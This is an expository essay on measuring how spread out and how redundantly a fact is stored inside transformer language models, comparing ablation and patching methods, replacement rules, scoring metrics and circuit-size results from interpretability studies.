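# Measuring how distributed a stored fact is inside a neural network

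## What it means for a fact to be spread out or stored redundantly

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. After the words "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of its probability on "Paris". It does this without looking anything up, because the information is stored somewhere in the numbers it learned during training. Researchers who study these networks' internals usually write such a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, use (France, capital-of, Paris). The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the object.

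Asking where the fact is stored combines two questions. The first is how spread out the fact is, meaning how many parts of the network must work together to produce "Paris". The second is how redundant it is, meaning how many separate sets of parts could each produce "Paris" without the others. A fact can score high on one and low on the other, and the simplest experiments do not distinguish the two.

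Anyone who edits a fact needs to know which parts of the network to change and whether an unchanged part will still produce the old answer. Removing a fact because it is private or dangerous requires knowing that the model has no other way to retrieve it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, from Alibaba, has 36. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the vector at "is" can receive information from the vector at "France". The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes one number from the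 vector at that position and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the output.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, write the work of a layer as a sum:

output = input + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Every head and every MLP reads from it and adds to it, so the model still produces some answer if a researcher deletes one of them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

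Weights are the numbers inside the heads and MLPs. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the values the network computes with those weights on one prompt, and they are gone when the run ends. From here on, a component means any unit of the network that a researcher can remove or replace, whether a single weight, a neuron, a head or a whole layer.

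### Taking components out and swapping them

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that should carry no information about the fact, such as zero or the component's average output. Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher runs the prompt "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of an MLP. The researcher then runs "The Colosseum is in", replaces the same MLP's output with the saved one, and measures how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

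The choice of the other prompt determines what such an experiment measures. If the saved activations come from "Il Colosseo è dentro", the components that stand out will be those that track the language of the text, and recall of the city may be unaffected.

Self-repair is a change in later components that offsets part of the damage when a researcher ablates an earlier one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 measurement in which later components compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. The ablation would therefore show only about 30 per cent of what the removed component contributed.

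### Four components, three wirings

Three example networks each have four components, A, B, C and D, and either produce "Paris" or fail to. The series network needs all four components to produce the answer. In the parallel network, any one is enough. In the paired network, A and B together are enough, and so are C and D, but a mixed pair such as A and C is not.

An erasing set is a set of components whose removal stops the network from giving the answer. A sufficient set is a set of components that can produce the answer without the others.

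| Network | Effect of removing any one component | Smallest erasing set | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series: A and B and C and D | The answer disappears | 1 | 4 |
| Parallel: A or B or C or D | None | 4 | 1 |
| Paired: (A and B) or (C and D) | None | 2 (one from each pair) | 2 (a whole pair) |

The last column is the spread. Redundancy is 1 in the series network, 4 in the parallel one and 2 in the paired one.

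Ablating A in the series network erases "Paris" because A is a bottleneck. The fact depends on all four components, which is as much spread as a network of four allows, so it would be wrong to conclude from the ablation that the fact is stored in A. A widely spread fact can have a small erasing set. In the series network, the spread is what makes the set small, because ablating any one of the components the answer needs is enough to erase it.

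Removing single components also misleads in the opposite direction. In the parallel and paired networks, no single removal has any effect, and the same is true of removing a component that has nothing to do with France. A researcher who tested the paired network by removing one component at a time would conclude that no part of it matters. This happens in practice. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the connections between components into AND, OR and ADDER gates. It traces the gaps in published circuits (the sets of components thought to produce a behaviour) to OR gates, which standard methods often detect only in part.

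### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary if the model can't produce the answer without it, and sufficient if the model can produce the answer with that component alone. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) points out that a circuit can be necessary without being sufficient if it performs one indispensable step of a task, and sufficient without being necessary if it duplicates another circuit.

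Patching can test either necessity or sufficiency, depending on the direction of the copy. To test necessity, the researcher copies activations from a corrupted prompt, such as one with the wrong country in it, into a run on the intact prompt and checks what breaks. To test sufficiency, the researcher copies activations from the intact prompt into the corrupted run and checks what restores the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but corrupting only one does not break it. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore tend to find one of these arrangements and miss the other.

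"Sufficient" also has a stronger and a weaker sense. Chang and Bergen test the stronger one by setting every other weight in the layers to zero and checking whether the remaining ones still perform the task. Patching tests the weaker one, because the rest of the model keeps running and the copied activation includes the results of earlier computation. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, since its saved value already contains the head's contribution. Patching therefore gives a sufficient set of one, although the computation used a head, a neuron and the vectors of two words. So a low count from patching is rather weak evidence that a fact has little spread.

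### Cut sets and path sets

Reliability theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies systems whose parts can fail, has long had names for these sets. A path set is a set of components whose working is enough to keep the system running, and a cut set is one whose failure is enough to stop it. For a stored fact, the path sets are the sufficient sets and the cut sets are the erasing sets.

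Marichal (2014), in *Structure functions and minimal path sets*, uses the paired network as an example. The network has two minimal path sets, AB and CD, and four minimal cut sets, AC, AD, BC and BD. Each of these cut sets contains a member of each path set. In general, a cut set always intersects every path set, because any path set left untouched would keep the system working. Ararat, Gürler and Ildız (2020), in *Constructive covers of a finite set*, state this rule for minimal sets.

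If a fact has several sufficient sets that share no components, an erasing set must include at least one component from each. So if removing a single component erases the fact, the fact cannot have two sufficient sets that share no components. A small erasing set therefore limits how redundantly the fact can be stored, but it doesn't show how widely the fact is spread.

The converse does not hold, because an answer can survive the loss of any one component without having a separate backup. Marichal gives another network of four components, in which the answer needs (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C and D). In both this network and the paired one, the smallest erasing set has two components, the smallest sufficient set has two, and four of the six possible pairs erase the answer. If components are removed in random order, the answer in either network fails at the second removal with probability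 2/3 and at the third with probability 1/3. Yet only the paired network has a separate backup, since any two sufficient sets in Marichal's other network share a component. Counting how many random removals an answer survives therefore cannot distinguish the two networks, and telling them apart requires looking for sufficient sets that share no components.

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its components makes it insufficient, but a smaller sufficient set may still exist. In the same network, B, C and D form a minimal sufficient set, although A and B are sufficient on their own. Hochman and colleagues use "minimal" in this sense for their sets of layers. A search that removes components until no more can be removed therefore gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set, and the true size may be much smaller.

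All of this assumes that putting a component back never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Marichal states the assumption explicitly (the system's state must be "nondecreasing" in each component), and it is usually safe for machines made of pumps and valves. It is false for neural networks, because some components lower the score of the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda list these negative components among the complications of patching. Suppose that A adds 3 points to "Paris", B takes away 5, C adds 5, and the model answers "Paris" whenever the total is above zero. The intact total is 3. Removing C lowers it to −2 and the model no longer answers "Paris", so C by itself is an erasing set. A alone gives 3, so A by itself is a sufficient set, and the two sets share no component.

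Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, produce the same effect with exclusive-or gates. They describe a circuit of three components that fails if any one is removed but still works if a particular two are removed together, because those two only cancel each other. Their strongest guarantees about minimal circuits depend on a monotonicity condition that rules out such cases. So if a real language model loses an answer after one component is removed, that is evidence against a backup, but not proof.

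### Storage and retrieval

Ablation and patching act on a model while it runs, so they directly locate something the run depends on. They do not directly show whether the fact is stored there.

Hochman and colleagues use an explanation from earlier work for how a model completes the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". On this account, early attention heads gather the pieces of the name onto its last token, early MLPs add facts about Merkel to the vector at that token, and later heads carry "German" from there to the end of the prompt. The knowledge, on this account, is stored in the MLPs, but damage at any of these steps can lose the answer, even damage to a head that only assembles names.

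One of their own experiments shows that something can be necessary for recalling a fact without storing it. For each of 2,000 facts per model, they found the layer after which the vector at the subject needed no further processing. From that layer upwards, they replaced the vector with one from a prompt about a different subject, and the correct prediction failed in more than 94 per cent of cases. The vector is therefore almost always necessary, but it can't store the fact because it is part of the residual stream, which has no weights and keeps nothing between runs.

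The same caution applies to layers. Hochman and colleagues list three things an indispensable layer might be doing: extracting part of the answer from the weights, preparing the subject's vector so that a later layer can extract it, or converting what was extracted into a readable form. They conclude that facts are stored across the weights of several layers, but their experiments establish only that several layers take part in retrieval. The conclusion is plausible, though by their own list some of those layers may hold no piece of the fact. They also use the distinction between storage and retrieval to explain an older puzzle, that edits often work best at places other than where localisation methods put the fact. They suggest, but have not shown, that an edit may succeed because it changes a step that retrieval cannot avoid.

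Retrieval also depends on the form of the question. Elhelo and colleagues searched four models for small sets of heads and neurons that a model needs to recall a fact in one format, such as an open question, but not in others, such as multiple choice or verifying a statement, and found such sets. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model, they tested facts about countries' official languages. Zeroing one of these sets cut accuracy in its own format by 29 to 89 per cent, and changed accuracy in the other formats, and on other facts in the same format, by no more than 8 per cent. Copying the set's activations into a prompt with the country's name blanked out recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. The sets for different formats barely overlapped, even when the search did not force them to differ.

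The several nearly separate sets for one fact look more like specialised routes than redundant copies. If they were interchangeable, removing one would do little damage because the others would compensate. Here, removing a set does a lot of damage in one format and almost none in the others. Elhelo and colleagues make the same distinction and leave open how many sets could serve a single format. Their search also favoured sets that affect only one format, so it provides little evidence about machinery that all the formats share.

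### What counts as one component

Every number above depends on the size of the unit, which the user chooses, as Hadad and colleagues note. Suppose a researcher can remove only whole layers from the paired network. If A and B are in one layer and C and D are in the next, the network looks parallel, because erasing the fact requires removing both layers. If A and C are in one layer and B and D are in the next, the network looks like a series, since removing either layer erases the fact. The wiring is the same in both cases, but the second arrangement hides the redundancy because each layer contains half of each route.

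Smaller units avoid this but create many more combinations to test. A model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion possible subsets of layers. There are far too many subsets of neurons or weights to test them all, so researchers use an optimiser that learns which neurons or weights to keep. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse units and refining from there, which is sensible, though a bottleneck at the level of layers may turn out to be several routes at the level of neurons.

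Chang and Bergen's results show that how distributed something appears can depend on whether we measure its share of the weights or count the layers and heads that contain some of it. They did not study facts, but looked for the weights a model needs to guess the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, a research model with about 805 million weights in its layers, 1.4 million were enough, or 0.17 per cent. The largest concentration was in the first layer's MLP, and the rest were scattered through the other layers. The attention parts held 17.9 per cent of the 1.4 million, spread across the heads. These weights are therefore a tiny share of the model, but some of them are in nearly all its layers and heads.

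## Choosing the facts, the questions and the score

Besides choosing the size of the unit to remove, a researcher decides beforehand which facts to test, how to ask for them, how to score the answer and what to compare the result with. Any of these decisions can change the conclusion about the same model.

### Recall or guesswork

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the writer's birthplace, or it may be relying on her Swedish-sounding name. In the second case, ablation would locate whatever links such names to Sweden, and the result would be irrelevant to the stored fact.

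Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, separated these cases for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and two Llama 2 models from Meta. They took seven relations, such as place of birth and citizenship, and wrote each one in at least five ways. A prediction counted as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it appeared for only one. They then checked the confident predictions for three shortcuts:

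- The answer overlaps with the subject's name.
- The model associates the name with the same place when the prompt asks only where the name is common.
- The model gives the same answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject.

To count as recall, a prediction had to be correct, confident and free of these shortcuts. The subject's Wikipedia page also had to have enough visitors to suggest that the training text covered the subject. The examples of pure shortcut use invented people, about whom no model could have stored facts. For instance, GPT-2 XL confidently predicts that the invented Serok Nuvrome is a citizen of Ukraine.

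They ran causal tracing on each group. This method corrupts the subject of a prompt, then restores the model's internal states one place at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. For recalled facts, the effect peaked in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject. For shortcuts, no position was decisive, and for guesses, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. When they mixed the three groups in roughly equal parts, the trace showed the same peak as for recalled facts, although about two-thirds of the prompts did not involve recall.

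Part of the reason is that recalled answers tend to have higher probabilities and so dominate a plain average. Saynova and colleagues therefore divided each effect by the damage that the corruption had done:

share restored = (P restored − P corrupted) / |P intact − P corrupted|

This gives every prompt equal weight, and it weakened the peak in the mixture without removing it.

Much of the early work on locating facts used 1,209 prompts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 that the model may answer using shortcuts and 365 that were too obscure for it to have memorised, with some prompts in both groups. That left about 478 that the model probably answers by recall. The true number may be lower, because CounterFact has only one wording per fact, so they could not screen out guesses. They also acknowledge that their filters miss some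 shortcuts.

When measuring redundancy, researchers can mistake a shortcut in the prompt for a backup copy of the fact. One CounterFact prompt says that someone "professionally plays the sport of ice", and the next word is "hockey" whoever the person is. The model would still answer correctly if a researcher removed everything it had stored about that player. A simple precaution is to corrupt the subject before removing anything. In 22 of the 1,209 prompts, this raised the probability of the answer, and in another 37 it lowered it by less than 40 per cent. Such prompts are poor tests of whether a model has stored a fact.

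### Wordings and formats

Where a fact seems to be stored can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing to find the layer in GPT-2 XL most responsible for the answer "Paris". It was layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. Two wordings about Seattle's Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, and Benz and colleagues say the variation needs proper study. But *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports a similar problem with neurons. It scores each fact by how consistently the same neurons are identified across rephrased questions, and finds many facts with low scores across several models, relations and localisation methods.

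A method may find different components for different wordings because it is noisy or because the model really does use different components. To find out which, a researcher can ablate the set found with one wording and test the model on others. For their search, Elhelo and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases for each question format, used five to find a set of components and tested the set on two others. A set that only disrupts one sentence would fail this test. They found largely separate components for separate formats, so a claim about the fact in general should be tested on other formats too.

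The score that indicates a total loss also depends on the question format. A model that has lost a fact should score near zero on an open question, but 25 per cent on a multiple-choice question with four options and 50 per cent on a true-or-false one. Elhelo and colleagues moved the correct option through every position and paired each true statement with a false one, so that a habit of choosing the first option or answering "true" would not be mistaken for knowledge.

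The prompts also determine whether the search finds neurons tied to the fact or to its subject. Paraphrases of one question can be used to find neurons tied to one fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) instead uses questions about different attributes of the same entity to find neurons tied to that entity. By the same logic, questions about France's capital, currency and language would identify components that handle France. Removing those components might stop the model from answering "Paris", but it would reveal little about how the model stores the fact that Paris is the capital.

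### Probability, logits and accuracy

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates and the difference between them is d, then

probability of "Paris" = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose that d is 6 in the intact model, and that components A and B each contribute 3.

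| Removed | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0.998 | Paris |
| A | 3 | 0.953 | Paris |
| A and B | 0 | 0.500 | Tie |

Removing A halves the logit difference, from 6 to 3, but lowers the probability of the correct answer by only 4.5 percentage points. Removing B afterwards lowers the probability by another 45 points, although A and B contribute equally to the logit difference. A researcher who looked only at the probability after the first removal would wrongly conclude that the model hardly needs A and that the fact is redundant. If B were a backup that compensated for the loss of A, the logit difference would have stayed near 6.

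Whether this network is redundant depends on what counts as expressing the fact. If "Paris" only has to be the top answer, A and B are each sufficient, so the spread is 1 and the redundancy is 2. If the model has to keep 90 per cent of its original margin, it needs both, so the spread is 2 and the redundancy is 1. Both definitions are legitimate, so readers can interpret a count of components only if the researcher states the threshold.

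The same problem is worse for accuracy and rank, because they change only when the answer crosses a threshold. If six components each added 1 to the margin, accuracy would stay the same through the first five removals and the whole loss would appear at the sixth. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous scores for exploring a model, and accept accuracy for a final check on whether the model still answers correctly. They also warn that log probability reflects changes well while the answer is unlikely but flattens once the answer is the model's first choice.

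Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, though it can mislead. It falls if an ablation lowers the logit for "Paris", but also if it raises the logit for "Rome". In a corrupted run, where the wrong answer starts with a high logit, general damage to the model can lower that logit and look like a partial recovery of the right answer. Reporting the two logits separately as well helps avoid these misreadings. Heimersheim and Nanda also advise computing several scores, which takes almost no extra computation once the model has run. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports both logits and probabilities because they give complementary information.

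The main comparison of these scores used models that are now old. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. They swapped the subject for a similar one, restored MLP outputs five layers at a time, and compared the effect at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens. The last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the choice of score decided which tokens seemed to matter more.

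Zhang and Nanda also showed that probability can hide components that work against the right answer. The smaller GPT-2 has an attention head that does this when the model has to work out which of two people received something. In the corrupted run the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03, which was barely enough for their test to detect. They missed the head when they measured probability but found it with the logit difference. With a stronger corruption that cut the probability to 0.0005, measuring probability also missed a second head of the same kind. A probability near 0 can't fall much further, just as a probability near 1, the case in the table, changes little when the answer loses support. They recommended the logit difference, and that advice has held up, although they tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters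 and only the restoring direction of patching.

### Other facts and general damage

An ablation that stops the model from saying "Paris" may have removed one fact, everything about capitals, or the ability to write English. Researchers can distinguish the first two cases by testing control facts, such as the capital of Germany. If the model can no longer name that either, the ablation has removed something that many facts share. Elhelo and colleagues used three-quarters of the other facts about a relation to guide each search and kept the rest for evaluation, because a search can end up sparing only the facts used to score it.

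*Darkness Visible* (2026) illustrates what can happen without such controls. It applies a method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2022 for finding "knowledge neurons" to a single layer of a model, using 20 prompts with different answers. Eight neurons each turned up for 16 to 19 of the prompts, which is hard to explain if each stores a particular fact. Zeroing the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 points on average. Twenty prompts are too few to settle what the neurons do, but the results show why researchers should check whether a set of neurons found for one fact also turns up for others.

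Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, detects general damage. When Benz and colleagues used an editing method to change a single fact about China in GPT-2 XL, perplexity rose fiftyfold. A similar edit to the fact about Germany's capital left perplexity normal. (A later version of the method fixes the fault.) Scoring only the edited fact would not have revealed the collapse. But perplexity cannot replace control facts, because a model could lose the facts about every capital in Europe with little effect on its average perplexity over ordinary text.

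### Search budgets and random sets

A set of components may also look important only because removing or copying that many components of any kind has an effect. Comparing it with a random set of the same size controls for this. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) used this control to study a habit, the preference of code-writing models for Python, and asked whether a small group of components produces it. They tested 55 combinations of ten open models, three other languages (Rust, C# and PHP), two sets of prompts and two search budgets.

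Their score was the probability of tokens that open code in the other language minus the probability of tokens that open Python code. They replaced each head and MLP with its average output, ranked them by the drop in the score, and kept the top 12 or 40 (the budget). They then added these candidates to a circuit until copying its activations into a Python prompt had 90 per cent of the effect of copying the full group's. To pass, the circuit had to shift the score towards the other language significantly more than 30 random sets of the same size did, after a correction for the number of tests.

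With a budget of 12, one of 15 combinations of base model and language passed. With a budget of 40, six passed, including that one. Four of the six shifted the score by less than 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1. The other two shifted it by 1.25, with a circuit of 4 components, and by 0.61, with a circuit of 39. Beating random sets therefore shows that a set matters, but not that it is small.

A budget of 12 components also limits the measured spread of a fact to 12. Ranking components by the effect of removing each one alone tends to place those with a working backup too low to be included. Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting results as a curve over a range of budgets, which seems right for facts as well.

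The prompts mattered even more. On short functions with a tag naming the language, the score differed by about 1.6 between prompts for the other language and prompts for Python. On real code from an existing collection, the difference was only about 0.01, because the model's next word rarely identified the language. No circuit passed on those prompts, but that is not evidence that the preference is widely distributed, because there was almost no preference to measure. The same holds for a fact that the intact model barely expresses on the chosen prompt.

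### What a report of spread must state

- The facts tested, and how the researcher separated recall from guesses and shortcuts.
- The wordings and formats, including which ones the search did not use.
- The score, its value in the intact model, and the threshold at which the fact counts as expressed.
- The unit of removal, the value that replaces a removed component, and the results at several budgets.
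- The effect on control facts and on perplexity.
- The effect of random sets of the same size, and how many the researcher drew.

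## Choosing what replaces a removed component

Removing a component always means replacing its output with some value. Even deleting it replaces its contribution to the residual stream with zero, which the later layers may never have received during training. The choice of value can change the conclusion from the model having only one route to a fact to the same model having a spare route.

### Four rules and what they test

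Let A(x) be a component's output on prompt x, M(x) the model's normal prediction, and M(x, a) its prediction when the researcher fixes the component's output at a. The four common rules differ only in the value of a. In the table, E is an average over prompts, and x′ is a randomly drawn reference prompt.

| Rule | Value of a | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a = 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | a = E[A(x′)] | The component's average output |
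| Resample | a = A(x′) | Its output on another prompt |
| Optimal | the a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))] | The constant that does the least damage |

The loss L measures how far the altered prediction is from the normal one. Li and Janson introduced the optimal rule in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). No formula gives the best constant, so they start from the mean and improve it with gradient descent.

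Suppose that a component outputs 5 on every prompt. It carries no information about France, but the later layers were trained with that 5 always present. Zero ablation removes the 5 and may disrupt those layers. The other three rules replace the 5 with another 5, so they change nothing. Zero ablation therefore measures the effect of removing the whole component, while the other rules measure the effect of removing only the information it carries on this prompt.

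Those three rules also depend on the choice of prompts. Averaging over many questions about capitals removes what distinguishes France from Italy but keeps whatever the questions share, such as the signal that a city's name comes next. Averaging over ordinary text removes most of that signal too. Averaging over paraphrases of "The capital of France is" removes almost nothing, because the component's output contains the same information about France for each paraphrase.

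Under all four rules, the replacement does not depend on x, so it gives the later layers no information about the prompt. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Two other common practices are only partial ablations. Adding random noise to A(x) leaves some of the original value in place. Taking the value from a matched prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is", keeps everything the two prompts have in common. This form of resampling is also called counterfactual or interchange ablation.

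### A worked example

A component outputs a = 6 on the prompt about France and 5 on average. The margin for "Paris" over the best wrong answer is

margin = 2(a − 5) + 1.5 if a is above 3

margin = 2(a − 5) if a is 3 or less

The component itself contributes 2(a − 5) to the margin. A second route to the answer adds 1.5, but only while a is above 3. In the intact model, the margin is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

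| Rule | a | Component's term | Second route | Margin | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 | No other route exists |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Another route is enough |
| Resample, first draw | 4 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | The fact is lost |
| Resample, second draw | 5.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | The component hardly matters |

Mean ablation reveals the second route. Zero ablation misses it because setting the component to zero switches the route off and also pushes the margin 10 points towards the wrong answer, which removing information alone would not do. Still, −10 is the correct forecast for anyone who intends to delete the component. The draws fail differently, since a value of 4 adds evidence for a different answer and a value of 5.5 leaves half of the original signal in place.

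Optimal ablation needs more than one prompt, because on this prompt alone the constant that best preserves the prediction is 6, the component's actual output, and the ablation would remove nothing. Suppose that half the prompts are like this one, and that on the other half the component outputs 4 and the opposite answer is right. With the constant a, the margin on those prompts is 2(5 − a), plus the same 1.5 while a is above 3. Raising a then increases the margin on one half by as much as it reduces the margin on the other. The best compromise is 5, so optimal and mean ablation agree, and both leave a margin of 1.5 on every prompt.

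Zero ablation gives a margin of −10 on half the prompts and +10 on the other half. The ablation pushes every prompt strongly towards the same answer, but the average margin is 0, which looks like a simple loss of information to a researcher who reports only the average.

Replacing a component's output with its mean can also hide a working route. If the second route needed *a* to be above 5.2 instead of 3, the mean of 5 would switch it off, and the margin would be 0 on every prompt. A constant of 5.3 would keep the route on and give margins of 2.1 and 0.9, which are closer to the intact margins on both halves. The component here never outputs 5, so there is no reason to expect the rest of the model to work well with that value.

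### Losing information and inserting it

Li and Janson separate the two kinds of damage in the example. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the damage caused by what the replacement inserts, which may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or may give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A researcher measuring how much a model depends on a component wants to measure the effect of deletion alone.

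They argue that no total ablation can give a lower average loss than the optimal constant, because that average is taken over the losses from individual constants, each weighted by how often the rule picks it. The optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than any other constant, so any extra loss under another rule must come from spoofing. The optimal constant may still spoof a little, since perhaps no value is entirely neutral. Its loss is therefore an upper limit on the loss caused by deletion alone.

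Li and Janson measured the gap in GPT-2 small, on the task of working out which of two people received something. For the median head or MLP, the loss under optimal ablation was 33 per cent of the loss under mean ablation, 18 per cent of the loss under resample ablation and 11 per cent of the loss under zero ablation. By their argument, about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component was spoofing. Zeroing also changed which components seemed important. They compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from matched prompts, where only the names differ. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

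They also tested facts in GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing normally corrupts the subject with random noise, but they replaced the subject's tokens with a constant, which they trained on 60 per cent of the facts and tested on the rest. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6 per cent to 8.7 per cent with the constant and to 12.3 per cent with noise, so noise had left some information about the subject in place. They then restored groups of five neighbouring attention layers at the end of the prompt. With the constant, the best group recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 per cent. With noise, those figures were 20.2 per cent and 7.0 per cent. A researcher who used noise would therefore have described recall as more spread out over the layers, in the same model and on the same facts.

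These results are from 2024 and from models that were already old, but the argument does not depend on the model. Applying it to a single fact takes care. If the answer to every training prompt is "Paris", gradient descent can find a constant that adds "Paris" directly to the residual stream, and the ablated component will look unnecessary. The prompts therefore need many different answers. Even then, the constant may supply what the answers have in common, and this effect can grow as a researcher replaces more components with trained constants.

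### The rule changes the size of the circuit

When a researcher removes most of a model's components to see which are enough for a task, most of the resulting model consists of replacements. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, did this with GPT-2 small. They worked backwards from the last layer, ablating one component at a time and removing it permanently if the predictions changed by less than a set threshold. The main task was to complete acronyms, such as predicting the last letter of "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer (".

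Zero ablation removed about 20 per cent of the model (not counting its vocabulary tables) before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation removed 33 per cent and kept 100 per cent accuracy, leaving only two attention heads and all the MLPs. Zero ablation also gave less consistent results from run to run. When the search could also remove MLPs, it produced a model that was 66 per cent smaller, with three heads and six MLPs, and was right 83.6 per cent of the time.

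García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the difference to spoofing. They argue that a zero is more likely than a mean to push later components outside their normal range, which makes more components seem necessary. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Mean ablation also gives smaller circuits because each removed component still contributes its average output as a fixed vector, whereas a zeroed component contributes nothing. They took the averages over acronym prompts, so the fixed vectors may supply part of the task, such as signaling that a capital letter comes next. The two heads are enough to perform the task only in combination with those vectors.

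Their circuits also contained only 20 to 57 per cent of the heads that earlier studies had identified by hand on three tasks. They attribute this partly to some of those studies using different replacement rules. A head that outputs nearly the same thing on every prompt can matter a great deal under zero ablation but not at all under mean ablation.

Li and Janson found that the choice of replacement can also change how good a known circuit looks. Researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand for the task with two people. With mean, resample or matched-prompt replacements, a search found circuits with fewer connections and 84 to 85 per cent less loss than the manual circuit. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less loss. The manual circuit is therefore fairly close to the best possible when optimal constants are used, but it seems to miss most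 of the mechanism under the other three replacements.

The most extreme disagreement is in *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026). The method retrains a model slightly so that a behaviour needs fewer connections between components. Each removed connection is given the value it has on a matched prompt with a different answer. One behaviour is completing a docstring, the comment that describes a Python function. Under the matched-prompt rule, the final docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B were right 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

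Under mean ablation, docstring circuits of 64 connections in Gemma-3-1B and 512 connections in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00, while one of 512 connections in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Retraining does not fully explain this sensitivity, because circuits from the original models were similarly sensitive when the search had removed a comparable share of their connections. The circuits that still worked after a change in what replaced the removed connections generally contained most of the model. Senthil Kumar therefore does not claim that the small circuits would work with everything else set to zero.

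Replacement values from a matched prompt supply almost everything except the answer, including the format, the position in the text and the signal that an argument's name comes next. The circuit then needs only to select the right name. So a claim that certain components are sufficient for a fact is incomplete unless the researcher says what replaced the others. Chang and Bergen's test is the strictest version of a sufficiency test, since it sets every other weight in the layers to zero. A set of components that passes with matched prompts may fail this test completely.

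### Where the rules agree

Two larger studies from 2026 repeated their experiments with a different replacement rule and reached the same conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including arithmetic and school science questions. For each task, they found the components that ranked in the top 10 per cent on at least half of the examples. They replaced each task's set of components, once with zeros and once with means, and measured accuracy on every task.

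Li and Subramani compared zero ablation with mean ablation across 180 combinations of model and tasks. The accuracy drops under the two rules had a correlation of 0.97 for sets of heads and MLPs, and 0.80 or 0.86 for sets of neurons, depending on how they ranked the neurons. The drops were also similar in size. Under zero ablation, removing a task's own heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by 0.56 of its original value more than removing a random set did. Under mean ablation, this gap was 0.59. The two rules differed most for some of the neuron sets in two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, where the gap was 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation but 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation.

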